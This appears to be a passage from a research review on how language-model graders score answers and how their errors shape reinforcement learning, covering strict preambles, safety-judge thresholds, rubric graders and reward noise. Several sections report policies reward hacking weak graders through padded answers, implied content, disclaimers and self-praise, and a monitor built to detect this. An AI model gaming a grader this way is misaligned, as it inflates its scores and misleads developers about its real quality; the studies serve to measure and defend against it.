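All of these judges had a reference answer to compare with. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested grading without one. Six judge configurations, built from one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, graded answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin then removed parts of the marking guidance for 12 of the questions while keeping the answers the same.

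Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer raised scores by only 0.016 of full marks. Removing the official answer too raised them by 0.074. Agreement between judges was 0.88 with the full rubric, 0.89 with only the official answer and 0.63 with neither. On this scale, 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a bonus that every answer received equally would not affect training. More seriously, the judges became worse at telling answers apart. On questions that could only be checked against the official answer, the spread between the answers' scores shrank to about a third. It did not shrink on a mathematics question that a judge could work out for itself. Lin concludes that without the official answer, a judge has to answer the question itself, so its own ability starts to matter.

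Lin found that the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, whereas Vaugrante and Hagendorff found large differences between models. These results are compatible because Lin looked at all the scores, while the differences Vaugrante and Hagendorff found concern which way a judge errs on the few problematic answers. Lin also tested fewer model families. No person marked the answers in Lin's study, so it shows that the judges were consistent but not that they agreed with human examiners.

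An official answer helps most when there is one right result. For the tap question, a judge couldn't tell from an official answer like "Shut the main valve, then unscrew the tap" whether the choice of valve was essential, so the criterion would still have to specify that.

Precise instructions can make a judge lenient. In one of thirty verdicts that a researcher checked by hand, the judge had guidelines to look for false claims about a particular subject, but the response discussed something else. The judge wrote that the response failed to address the question, then passed it because it contained no false claims about the subject. This single case doesn't show how often judges do this.

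However, a hypothetical example can show the mechanism. If a rubric for the tap question listed only dangerous instructions to avoid, the answer "Good luck with your kitchen" would get full marks.

### A preamble that stopped graders from grading

The most detailed evidence on strict instructions comes from *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), which used two university programming examinations, one in computer vision with 570 students and one in machine learning with 1,038. Two people had independently graded every submission. On the vision examination, marked out of 35, their marks differed by 2.61 points on average.

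The graders received the question, the rubric, a reference solution and the student's code. Habibullah and colleagues then varied a short preamble. The neutral version described the grader as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict version had three sentences:

- "You are a HARSH teaching assistant."
- An order to award "the MINIMUM defensible score" to work that was incomplete, had bugs or departed from the rubric.
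- "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

With the neutral preamble, 17 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had average errors of 2.9 to 7.5 points, measured against the mean of the two human grades. Habibullah and colleagues considered a model usable if its average error was at most 8 points, about three times the difference between two human graders. With the strict preamble, 14 of the 17 models exceeded that limit. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 points out of 35.

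Larger models were not reliably safer. The two largest, both from the Qwen family, stayed within the range, and a model with 7 billion parameters stayed just inside its limit, but one with 106 billion had an average error of 21 points. Closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also became harsher but remained usable. GPT-5.5's error on this examination rose from 2.4 to 4.4 points.

To find out which words raised the error, Habibullah and colleagues first kept the last two sentences and changed only the adjective. Across five models, switching between "STRICT", "RIGOROUS" and "FAIR" changed a model's error by about 1 to 2 points. Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25 points when the prompt called the assistant "FAIR" and kept both sentences. Adding "harsh" to the neutral preamble, without the two sentences, raised its error from 3.7 to 4.2 points.

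The two sentences were then tested separately on three models. An error of about 26 means that the model gave everyone zero, because the average human mark was roughly 26.

| Average error, out of 35 | Neutral preamble | "HARSH" only | "HARSH" and minimum score | "HARSH" and no partial credit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.5 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 12.9 | 20.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.7 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
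| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 8.5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

The adjective alone moved each model by less than 2 points. Either of the other sentences had a much larger effect, though which was more harmful varied by model. Two other severe preambles, which asked for rigour or exactness without these sentences, each pushed only 2 of 13 models out of the usable range.

The instruction to give the minimum defensible score is the closest these experiments come to the legal rule of interpreting ambiguous words against their writer. Courts use that rule only as a last resort, but the small models seem to have applied it much more widely, deducting marks from work that left little room for doubt.

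The sentence about partial credit contradicts the rubric, which awards marks for individual steps. It also depends on whether the code runs, which the graders could only guess because they never ran the code or saw its output.

Some graders' explanations suggest that they were following both instructions at once. In one case, both human graders gave a student 12 out of 12 on a question, but the model gave zero even though its explanation listed 10 points' worth of completed steps. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations from two models and found such contradictions in 20% and 43% of the submissions that had received zero on that question.

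Removing the detailed breakdown of marks made the errors larger in all five models tested, whereas it should have made them smaller if the conflict were the whole explanation. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that the breakdown may instead have kept scores higher by reminding the model of the marks already earned, but they leave the cause open.

### Why the same preamble helped on another examination

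On the machine learning examination, marked out of about 65, the strict preamble made ten of the 17 open models worse and seven better. The difference between this result and the one on the vision examination came mostly from how the models graded with the neutral preamble. On the machine learning examination, 15 of the 17 had given more marks than people did, often many more. On the vision examination, only a few had, and none by more than 1.7 points.

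| | Vision: neutral bias | Vision: error, neutral → strict | Machine learning: neutral bias | Machine learning: error, neutral → strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −2.7 | 4.5 → 14.9 | +10.4 | 11.1 → 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.2 | 3.1 → 9.8 | +10.3 | 10.6 → 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −7.4 | 7.5 → 20.3 | −0.2 | 4.6 → 13.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | −1.7 | 2.4 → 4.4 | +1.2 | 3.5 → 3.7 |

The same preamble tripled Qwen3-Coder-30B's error on one examination and halved it on the other. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had not been generous on either examination, and the preamble increased its error on both. On the second examination, GPT-5.5 went from 1.2 points too generous to 1.4 points too harsh, so a developer who tracked only the size of the error would have missed the change.

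Habibullah and colleagues caution against treating these improvements as evidence of better judgement. The harsh instructions offset part of the models' existing leniency, and nothing suggests that the models read the code more carefully. Lenient instructions can also reduce error by offsetting a model's existing harshness. GPT-5.4 had been marking the vision examination 4.5 points too low, and a lenient preamble reduced its error from 4.7 to 2.7 points. On the machine learning examination, the lenient preamble nearly doubled its error, from 4.3 to 8.3 points.

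Correcting a grader's average score can also leave its ranking of answers wrong. Suppose a grader gives vague answers 10 marks too many and clear answers none too many. A preamble that lowers every score by 5 marks would reduce the average error if vague answers were common, but under GRPO the vague answers would keep the same advantage over the clear ones. For training, an instruction has to change how the grader treats the answers it misreads.

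### Repairing the grader with human marks

Habibullah and colleagues tried two repairs that change only the prompting. The first asked the grader about one row of the rubric at a time, in the hope that small, concrete questions would make it less likely to give zero. This brought only one of four models back into the usable range. Llama-3.1-8B gave no credit on any row, just as it had given none on any question. Grading each criterion separately, as graders in rubric-based training do, therefore doesn't protect against a bad general instruction.

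The second repair was to grade each answer twice, once with the strict preamble and once with the neutral one, and to use a third call to settle any differences. Accuracy recovered for all four models, but only to about the level of the neutral preamble alone, at three times the cost.

Light fine-tuning worked much better. Habibullah and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained five models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 human-graded answers from both examinations and tested them on students whose answers were not in the training data. The average error fell from 5.5 to 1.9 points on the vision examination and from 8.0 to 3.4 on the other. Both errors were smaller than the difference between two human graders, but the models were compared with the average of two graders, which is a slightly easier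 target than one grader's score.

After this training, the three severe preambles increased any model's error by at most 0.32 points, whereas the strict preamble had previously added almost 20 points to one model's error. Models trained on one examination generally improved on the other too, though less than models trained on both.

A grader that doesn't respond to an instruction to refuse partial credit may also not respond to a sensible new reading rule, a drawback not tested in the study. A developer who wants to change the standard might then need new human-graded examples instead of just a new sentence in the prompt. Prompts still had some effect, since a lenient preamble moved one model's scores by up to 1.8 points. Both examinations came from one university and tested code, so the repair may work less well for advice written in prose.

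### Moving the threshold on safety judges

The strict preamble in the examination study gave general orders about marks, whereas *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) changed the threshold in the rules that a judge applies. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a set of written safety rules, then decided whether the behaviour was safe. The strict and lenient rules covered the same risks, but the strict version might use "must not" or "any violation" where the lenient one used "should avoid" or "clear and significant violations".

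Each judge assessed 200 records under both versions:

| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

All but one of the 516 changes went in the expected direction, so the judges clearly responded to the threshold. But the same rewording changed DeepSeek-V3.2's judgments more than twice as often as Claude Haiku 4.5's, and the test does not establish which judge changed by the right amount. The sample also had a far higher proportion of ambiguous records than the benchmark it came from, so the rates would probably be lower on typical cases.

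Weng and colleagues also rewrote the rules without changing their meaning, and three human annotators checked every rewrite. A judge's verdicts vary slightly even when it runs the same prompt twice. Beyond that variation, moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the start changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge tested, showed no such additional changes.

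Adding irrelevant version numbers and notes from a review committee also changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A developer who tidies up a grader's prompt during a training run may therefore unintentionally change the rewards. They should regrade some old answers with the new prompt before using it.

### Choosing instructions for a particular judge

The same sentence in a prompt can make one judge more accurate and another much less accurate, so a developer needs to know how a judge errs before telling it to be stricter or more lenient. To find out, the developer needs to compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample that includes enough doubtful answers, and count false acceptances and false rejections separately. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, overall accuracy would not have distinguished the judges, and the share of errors that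 were false acceptances would have made DeepSeek V4 Pro look safer than it was.

If a judge is passing answers like B, "Pass only if the answer says which valve to shut" is a better instruction than "be strict" because it addresses the actual error. The experiments with adjectives suggest that "be strict" would do little. Even a specific instruction needs testing, though. The instruction never to give partial credit was specific too, and it failed, partly because it conflicted with the rubric and depended on something the grader couldn't see.

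None of these prompts told a judge to credit what the intended reader would understand, or to read ambiguous wording against its writer only as a last resort. The preambles and safety rules changed how severe a judge was, which is different from how much unstated meaning it reads into an answer. A grader could penalize errors in the code harshly and still credit the student for a missing step.

The answers in these studies also could not adapt to the judges, because the students had finished their examinations before any model graded them and the language models never learned from the verdicts. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the answers adapt. Over six rounds, they revise the instructions given to a model that answers legal questions, using feedback from either a lenient or a strict judge,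 and then have the opposite judge grade the results. If an improvement disappears when the judge changes, it probably came from suiting the first judge's habits.

Revising a prompt for six rounds is mild pressure compared with reinforcement learning, which can reward the same misreading thousands of times.

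## What models learn from a grader that credits unstated content

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the effects of that heavier pressure by training models with rubric graders of different quality. They saved copies of each model during training and had a panel of stronger judges look for credit that the answers hadn't earned. Their experiment is the most direct evidence so far on what a policy learns when its grader fills gaps in the answers.

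### Two graders and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO in four runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Both graders received the same instructions. The policy was given the question but not the rubric. Its reward was the share of the rubric's total weight carried by criteria that the grader judged in the answer's favour, so with ten equally weighted criteria, one undeserved acceptance adds 0.1.

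The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy. In medicine, the weak grader accepted an answer that the panel rejected in 10.3% of its verdicts, and rejected an answer that the panel accepted in 6.8%. In science the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The strong grader's errors were also more often acceptances than rejections, but they were much rarer.

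A separate test compared all the judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as passed or failed. It scored each judge by macro-F1, which combines the share of the experts' verdicts the judge reproduces with the share of its own verdicts that are right, and weights passes and fails equally. A perfect score is 100.

| Judge | Agreement with panel: medicine | Agreement with panel: science | Macro-F1 against experts: medicine | Macro-F1 against experts: science |
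|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grader | 82.9% | 75.8% | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong grader | 92.1% | 92.1% | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 95.3–97.2% | 95.8–96.9% | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

For the panel members, the agreement columns compare each judge with the other two. The judges agree with one another far more than with the experts, so they may share habits that the experts don't. The strong grader matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejects something the strong grader accepted, an expert might side with either. The weak grader agreed less with both the panel and the experts, but the gap was smaller with the experts.

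The experts had marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their marks provide little evidence of how well the panel judges a policy that has adapted to a weak grader over hundreds of training steps.

### How undeserved credit grew

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject. A criterion is newly credited when the training grader accepts it after rejecting it earlier in training. If the grader newly credits 20 criteria, and the judges unanimously reject 8, unanimously accept 9 and split over 3, the exploitation rate is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. Split votes don't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative unless all three judges are too strict in the same way.

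| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two in three new credits were undeserved. This rate can rise without the policy collecting undeserved credits any faster. If 39 of 100 new credits are undeserved early on and 39 of 60 are undeserved later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because the number of deserved credits fell from 61 to 21.

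The panel's scores confirm that real improvement stopped. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then slipped to 0.35. The weak grader's scores peaked much later. The policy still finished above its starting point in both fields, so training with the weak grader did improve it.

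HealthBench, with its physician-written rubrics, gives a check from outside the training data. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations, using GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| | Before training | Peak | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the weak grader | 0.214 | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.277 |
| Trained with the strong grader | 0.214 | 0.319 (step 350) | 0.316 |

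The policy with the weak grader lost about a fifth of what it had gained, while the other kept nearly all of its gain.

Each setting had only one training run, a weakness that Gupta and Joshi point out in several of the field's central results. The error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Two further sets of runs make it unlikely that the weak grader's results were due to chance. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger policies better scores, but at all three sizes the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

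In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with newer policies from the Qwen3 family. They again used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, and checked it every 20 steps against a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much. The policies answered benchmark questions outside their training data. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

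At step 600, the two judges disagreed almost entirely in one direction:

| Share of all criteria, 8-billion-parameter policy | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader accepts | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Stronger judge accepts | 48.7% | 46.0% |
| Only the training grader accepts | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Only the stronger judge accepts | 2.5% | 0.1% |

In the earlier study, the same grader wrongly rejected the untrained policy's medical answers two thirds as often as it wrongly accepted them. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and reference judges, but it fits a policy that has moved towards answers the grader overrates. The studies share an author as well as a grader, so the second is not a fully independent replication.

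In the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, answers trained under the weak grader grew to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science. Yang and colleagues describe answers from late in training that were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Such an answer mentions many of a rubric's subjects without saying what the criteria ask for, but a grader that fills in unstated content can still give it credit.

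### Noticing the decline without a panel

A developer who trains with a cheap grader may not be able to pay for a panel, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. At each checkpoint, they gave the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then calculated how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. They call this difference the self-internalization gap. It shrinks as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it.

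The gap kept narrowing under the strong grader, but under the weak grader it began to widen at about the time the panel's score peaked. In the three medical runs with the weak grader, stopping when the gap was smallest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its peak, on a 100-point scale. Stopping when the training grader's score was highest would have left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below.

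In the same measurements, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it was shown the medical criteria, twice the best score it reached without them through training with the weak grader. This doesn't prove that the policy already had the knowledge, because many criteria contain the fact they ask for. A policy that is shown "Says to shut the main water valve" can repeat it without knowing anything about plumbing.

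### What the graders wrongly credited

For every criterion that the training grader accepted and the whole panel rejected, GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the grader had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types. The tap question supplies an invented example of each:

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Answer wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
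| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | "Says to shut the main valve and drain the pipe" | "Shut the main valve, then unscrew the tap." |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | "Says to shut the main water valve before removing the tap" | "Unscrew the tap carefully so you don't flood the kitchen." |
| Matching at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | "Says to shut the main water valve before removing the tap" | "Close the valve under the sink, then unscrew the tap." |

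Graders misjudge compound criteria when an answer leaves out one of several conditions, or gives two items where the criterion asks for three. They get details wrong when they accept a related thing in place of the right one, as with the valve under the sink, or when they check only the subject, in which case they might accept "Valves matter in any plumbing job".

Implicit content has two subtypes. In one, the required claim never appears and the grader infers it from context, as in the flooding example. In the other, the claim appears without the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also requires. For example, a criterion might require the answer to explain that the main valve is safer because old valves under sinks can leak. An answer that says only "Shut the main valve" omits the reason, but a generous grader assumes the writer had it in mind.

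Some of the credits for implied content may have been fair. If a criterion asked only for the water to be turned off, most people would understand that from "With the water off, unscrew the tap", but a judge who demanded an explicit statement would reject it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't count how many of the disputed answers had conveyed their point to a reader. GPT-5.4 couldn't suggest that a credit was fair, because its instructions required every sentence to begin "The verifier failed because it". It was also a member of the panel whose verdicts it was explaining.

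The mix of failures hardly changed during training and was similar in medicine and science. It was also similar for the weak and strong graders, although the strong grader made far fewer errors. One possible explanation is that these distinctions are difficult for all model graders. Another is that a single model described every error in the same format, which hid real differences.

The most common failure is the one the grading instructions addressed most directly, by requiring every part of a criterion to be met. A written rule of this kind is therefore not enough to stop the error. The rule may still have helped, since the graders were never run without it.

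For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show what a stricter reading standard would achieve. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the grader model but not its instructions. GPT-OSS-120B differs from GPT-4o-mini in many ways. For example, it reasons before giving a verdict, which could explain part of the difference in results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares small judges that reason with judges of the same size that don't. Policies trained with the reasoning judges exploited them less severely, though the policies' quality still fell as training went on.

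Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, varied the strictness of a single judge. The models they trained answered short factual questions or said "I don't know", which earned half a point. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and Yue and Vance moved the threshold for accepting it. At the lenient default, Llama-3.1-8B never learned to abstain. It gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key set the rewards. At the strictest threshold, it refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known before training. Both extremes did damage, but the threshold controls how sure the judge must be rather than how much unstated meaning it supplies, so the effect of supplying more or less meaning on training remains untested.

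### Better grading and worse answers

Even when a grader credits exactly what an answer states, training against it can make answers worse. The policy learns to state everything the rubric lists, but a rubric leaves out much of what makes an answer good.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained by the strong grader. They took 500 questions and compared its answers with those of the original model. When the three panel judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When the same judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

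| Ratings without a rubric | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included. A model sorted the 12,956 criteria for these questions by what the grader had to check. About 90% of the weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

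| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Avoiding a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

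Disclaimers, which are easy to add to any medical answer, improved the most. Specific statements, which carry half the weight, improved much less. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A comparable answer about the tap would include the instruction to shut the main valve among thirty other precautions. A literal grader would have to credit that answer, although someone at the sink might give up before finding the instruction.

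This pattern is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the rubrics caused the decline. They looked at changes within each question so that hard questions wouldn't distort the result. As answers satisfied more of the presence criteria, they also contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false showed no such link. False claims may have increased only because the answers were longer. The judges rated factual correctness by the number of false claims rather than their share, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating.

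The judges' instructions also favoured the shorter model by emphasising factual correctness and placing a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Many readers of medical advice would agree with that preference, but different instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the original. Mahmoud and colleagues had checked the panel against experts only on single criteria, which is a different task from choosing the better of two whole answers.

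The strong grader still did less harm than the weak one. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, they fell by 0.31 and 1.65, respectively. Answers also grew less under the strong grader in both fields, although a grader that requires explicit statements might be expected to encourage padding. The science policy trained with the strong grader came closest to matching the original model, but its answers won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

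On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight is on avoiding faults, the same medical policy lost only 0.24 points in overall quality. That fits the idea that penalties help, though the questions also differ in other ways. Answers grow longer under other rubrics and graders as well. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), answers to professional questions became longer with every training grader tried, and by the end of training between 35% and 96% of them were cut off at the length limit. Those runs had no effective penalty for drifting from the original model.

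### Adding a known bias to a grader

Mahmoud and colleagues studied errors that were mixed together and that only other judges could identify. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) simplified the problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by creating the error themselves. One judge scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature and added 0.5 if it was present. Because the two scores were separate, the researchers could see exactly when the policy, Qwen3-4B, began to exploit the bonus.

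They tried four features: certain words, friendly closing phrases, a fixed format, and praise of the answer by its own writer. Each feature had one run on medical conversations from HealthBench and one on a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs:

| Feature and task | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing, medicine | 68 | 1.02 |
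| Certain words, medicine | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise, medicine | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often a feature appeared in good and bad answers from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers. Exploitation started early for features that appeared about equally often in both, or slightly more often in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for real quality keeps such features in use until the bonus becomes the main thing reinforcing them. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 changed when exploitation started but not the general pattern.

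If the pattern extends to reading errors, a policy should quickly discover a grader's leniency towards implied content, because good answers and over-credited ones have a lot in common. For example, an answer that discusses flooding is more likely to mention the valve than one that ignores water altogether. This is an inference from six runs with much cruder features, but it would fit the medical run with the weak grader, where 39% of new credits were already undeserved at the first checkpoint.

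Self-praise took the longest to learn, but it lowered the benchmark score the most. The grader in this case directly rewarded claims such as "This covers every safety precaution". A policy trained on HealthBench without any bonus improved from 42.8 to 47.4 on that benchmark. With the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1, below the untrained model. It scored 44.4 with the bonus for certain words and 43.2 with the bonus for friendly closings.

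The two studies have complementary weaknesses. Wang and colleagues can attribute the decline to a particular error because they also ran the same training without the bonus. Their clean judge is also a model, but two of the researchers checked a sample of its scores by hand and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, none of their four features involves unstated content. Mahmoud and colleagues found that ordinary graders make errors over unstated content, but they had no run that removed only those errors.

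The added biases were also easier to spot. Wang and colleagues built a monitoring agent that read the training answers and the combined scores without knowing which feature earned the bonus. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. It could search for phrases that became more common during training, such as "feel free to ask". An answer that leaves out half of a compound criterion contains no such phrase, so a monitor would have to compare the answer with the rubric and decide, as the grader does, how charitably to read it.

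## How wrong acceptances and wrong rejections affect training

In the rubric experiments, graders made many kinds of error at once, and researchers had to rely on other judges to identify the wrong verdicts. Arithmetic problems, short programs and factual questions have known answers, so researchers can choose which errors the grader makes and then measure what the policy actually learned.

### How random errors weaken the signal

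Suppose a grader errs at random, so that its chance of misjudging an answer depends on whether the answer is correct and on nothing else. A wrong answer then earns a reward of 1 as often as the false acceptance rate, and a correct answer earns it except when the grader makes a false rejection. On average, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

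Youden's index, J, is the share of correct answers a grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones. The lenient grader from the first examples, which accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of correct ones, has a J of 0.78. GRPO subtracts the group's average from every reward, which leaves the difference between correct and wrong answers unchanged. An analyst estimating true accuracy can correct for the grader's errors with a formula that divides by J, but a policy trained on the grader's rewards gets a weaker signal.

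J counts both errors equally, so graders with opposite leanings can share one. They can still train a policy at different speeds because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by this standard deviation. For a lenient and a strict grader with mirror-image error rates, the difference in advantage is:

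| Grader | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects correct answers | J | 10% of answers correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Lenient | 28% | 2% | 0.70 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 2.45 |
| Strict | 2% | 28% | 0.70 | 2.45 | 1.45 | 1.47 |

When 10% of the answers are correct, the lenient grader accepts 35% of all answers and the strict one accepts 9%. Rewards vary most when acceptances and rejections are evenly split, so dividing by this variation weakens the lenient grader's signal more. When 90% are correct, it weakens the strict grader's signal more. By this formula, leniency does the most harm early in training, and strictness does the most harm late. But the formula assumes large groups. In a small group, a strict grader may reject every answer, and the policy then learns nothing from that group.

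### Which random error costs more

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran each program against tests, flipped some of the results at random, and trained for 1,410 steps with groups of eight programs. They ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
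|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved whenever J was positive, hardly changed at zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. At a J of 0.3, false acceptances lowered performance by 1.4 points more than false rejections did.

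Rad and colleagues connect that difference to their prediction for the end of training. But they predict that the last errors disappear faster when a grader makes no false rejections, which would imply the opposite result. The formula for the difference in advantage explains the result better. With 12.8% of programs correct, it gives 1.56 for the grader that makes only false rejections and 0.68 for the one that makes only false acceptances. The calculation is rough because problems vary in difficulty and the groups were small, but this policy never got past the early stage in which leniency should do more harm.

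The theory also predicts that any grader with a positive J eventually brings the policy to the same accuracy as a perfect grader would, but the runs were too short to test this. Many developers also penalise a policy for drifting from the original model. Rad and colleagues calculate that with this penalty, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so longer training would not make up for a poor grader.

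Plesner and colleagues also flipped test results while training Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. When they flipped the results for whole groups of answers, the average score stayed within one point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, though the range of uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 30%, the score stayed within about two points. Flipping the results for 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping 10% of groups lowered it to 0.891. A flipped group pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction but leaves the other groups correct, whereas flipping individual results distorts the comparisons within many groups.

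Tolerance for random errors also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false acceptance and false rejection rates, but they caution that the results can't show which error is worse. In their design, one random draw decides whether all the correct results in a group are marked as failed, and another decides whether all the failed results are marked as passed. If only one of these happens, every answer in the group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If both happen, the rewards are reversed. With rates of 30% and 5%, the rewards are right in 66.5% of groups, identical in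 32% and reversed in 1.5%, regardless of which error has which rate. The two ways of assigning these rates gave scores of 0.900 and 0.905.

Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to prioritize precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. But in the revised version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish this preference. The evidence that random false acceptances are worse than random false rejections therefore comes mainly from the 1.4-point difference in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, and false rejections may be worse for a policy that is already good.

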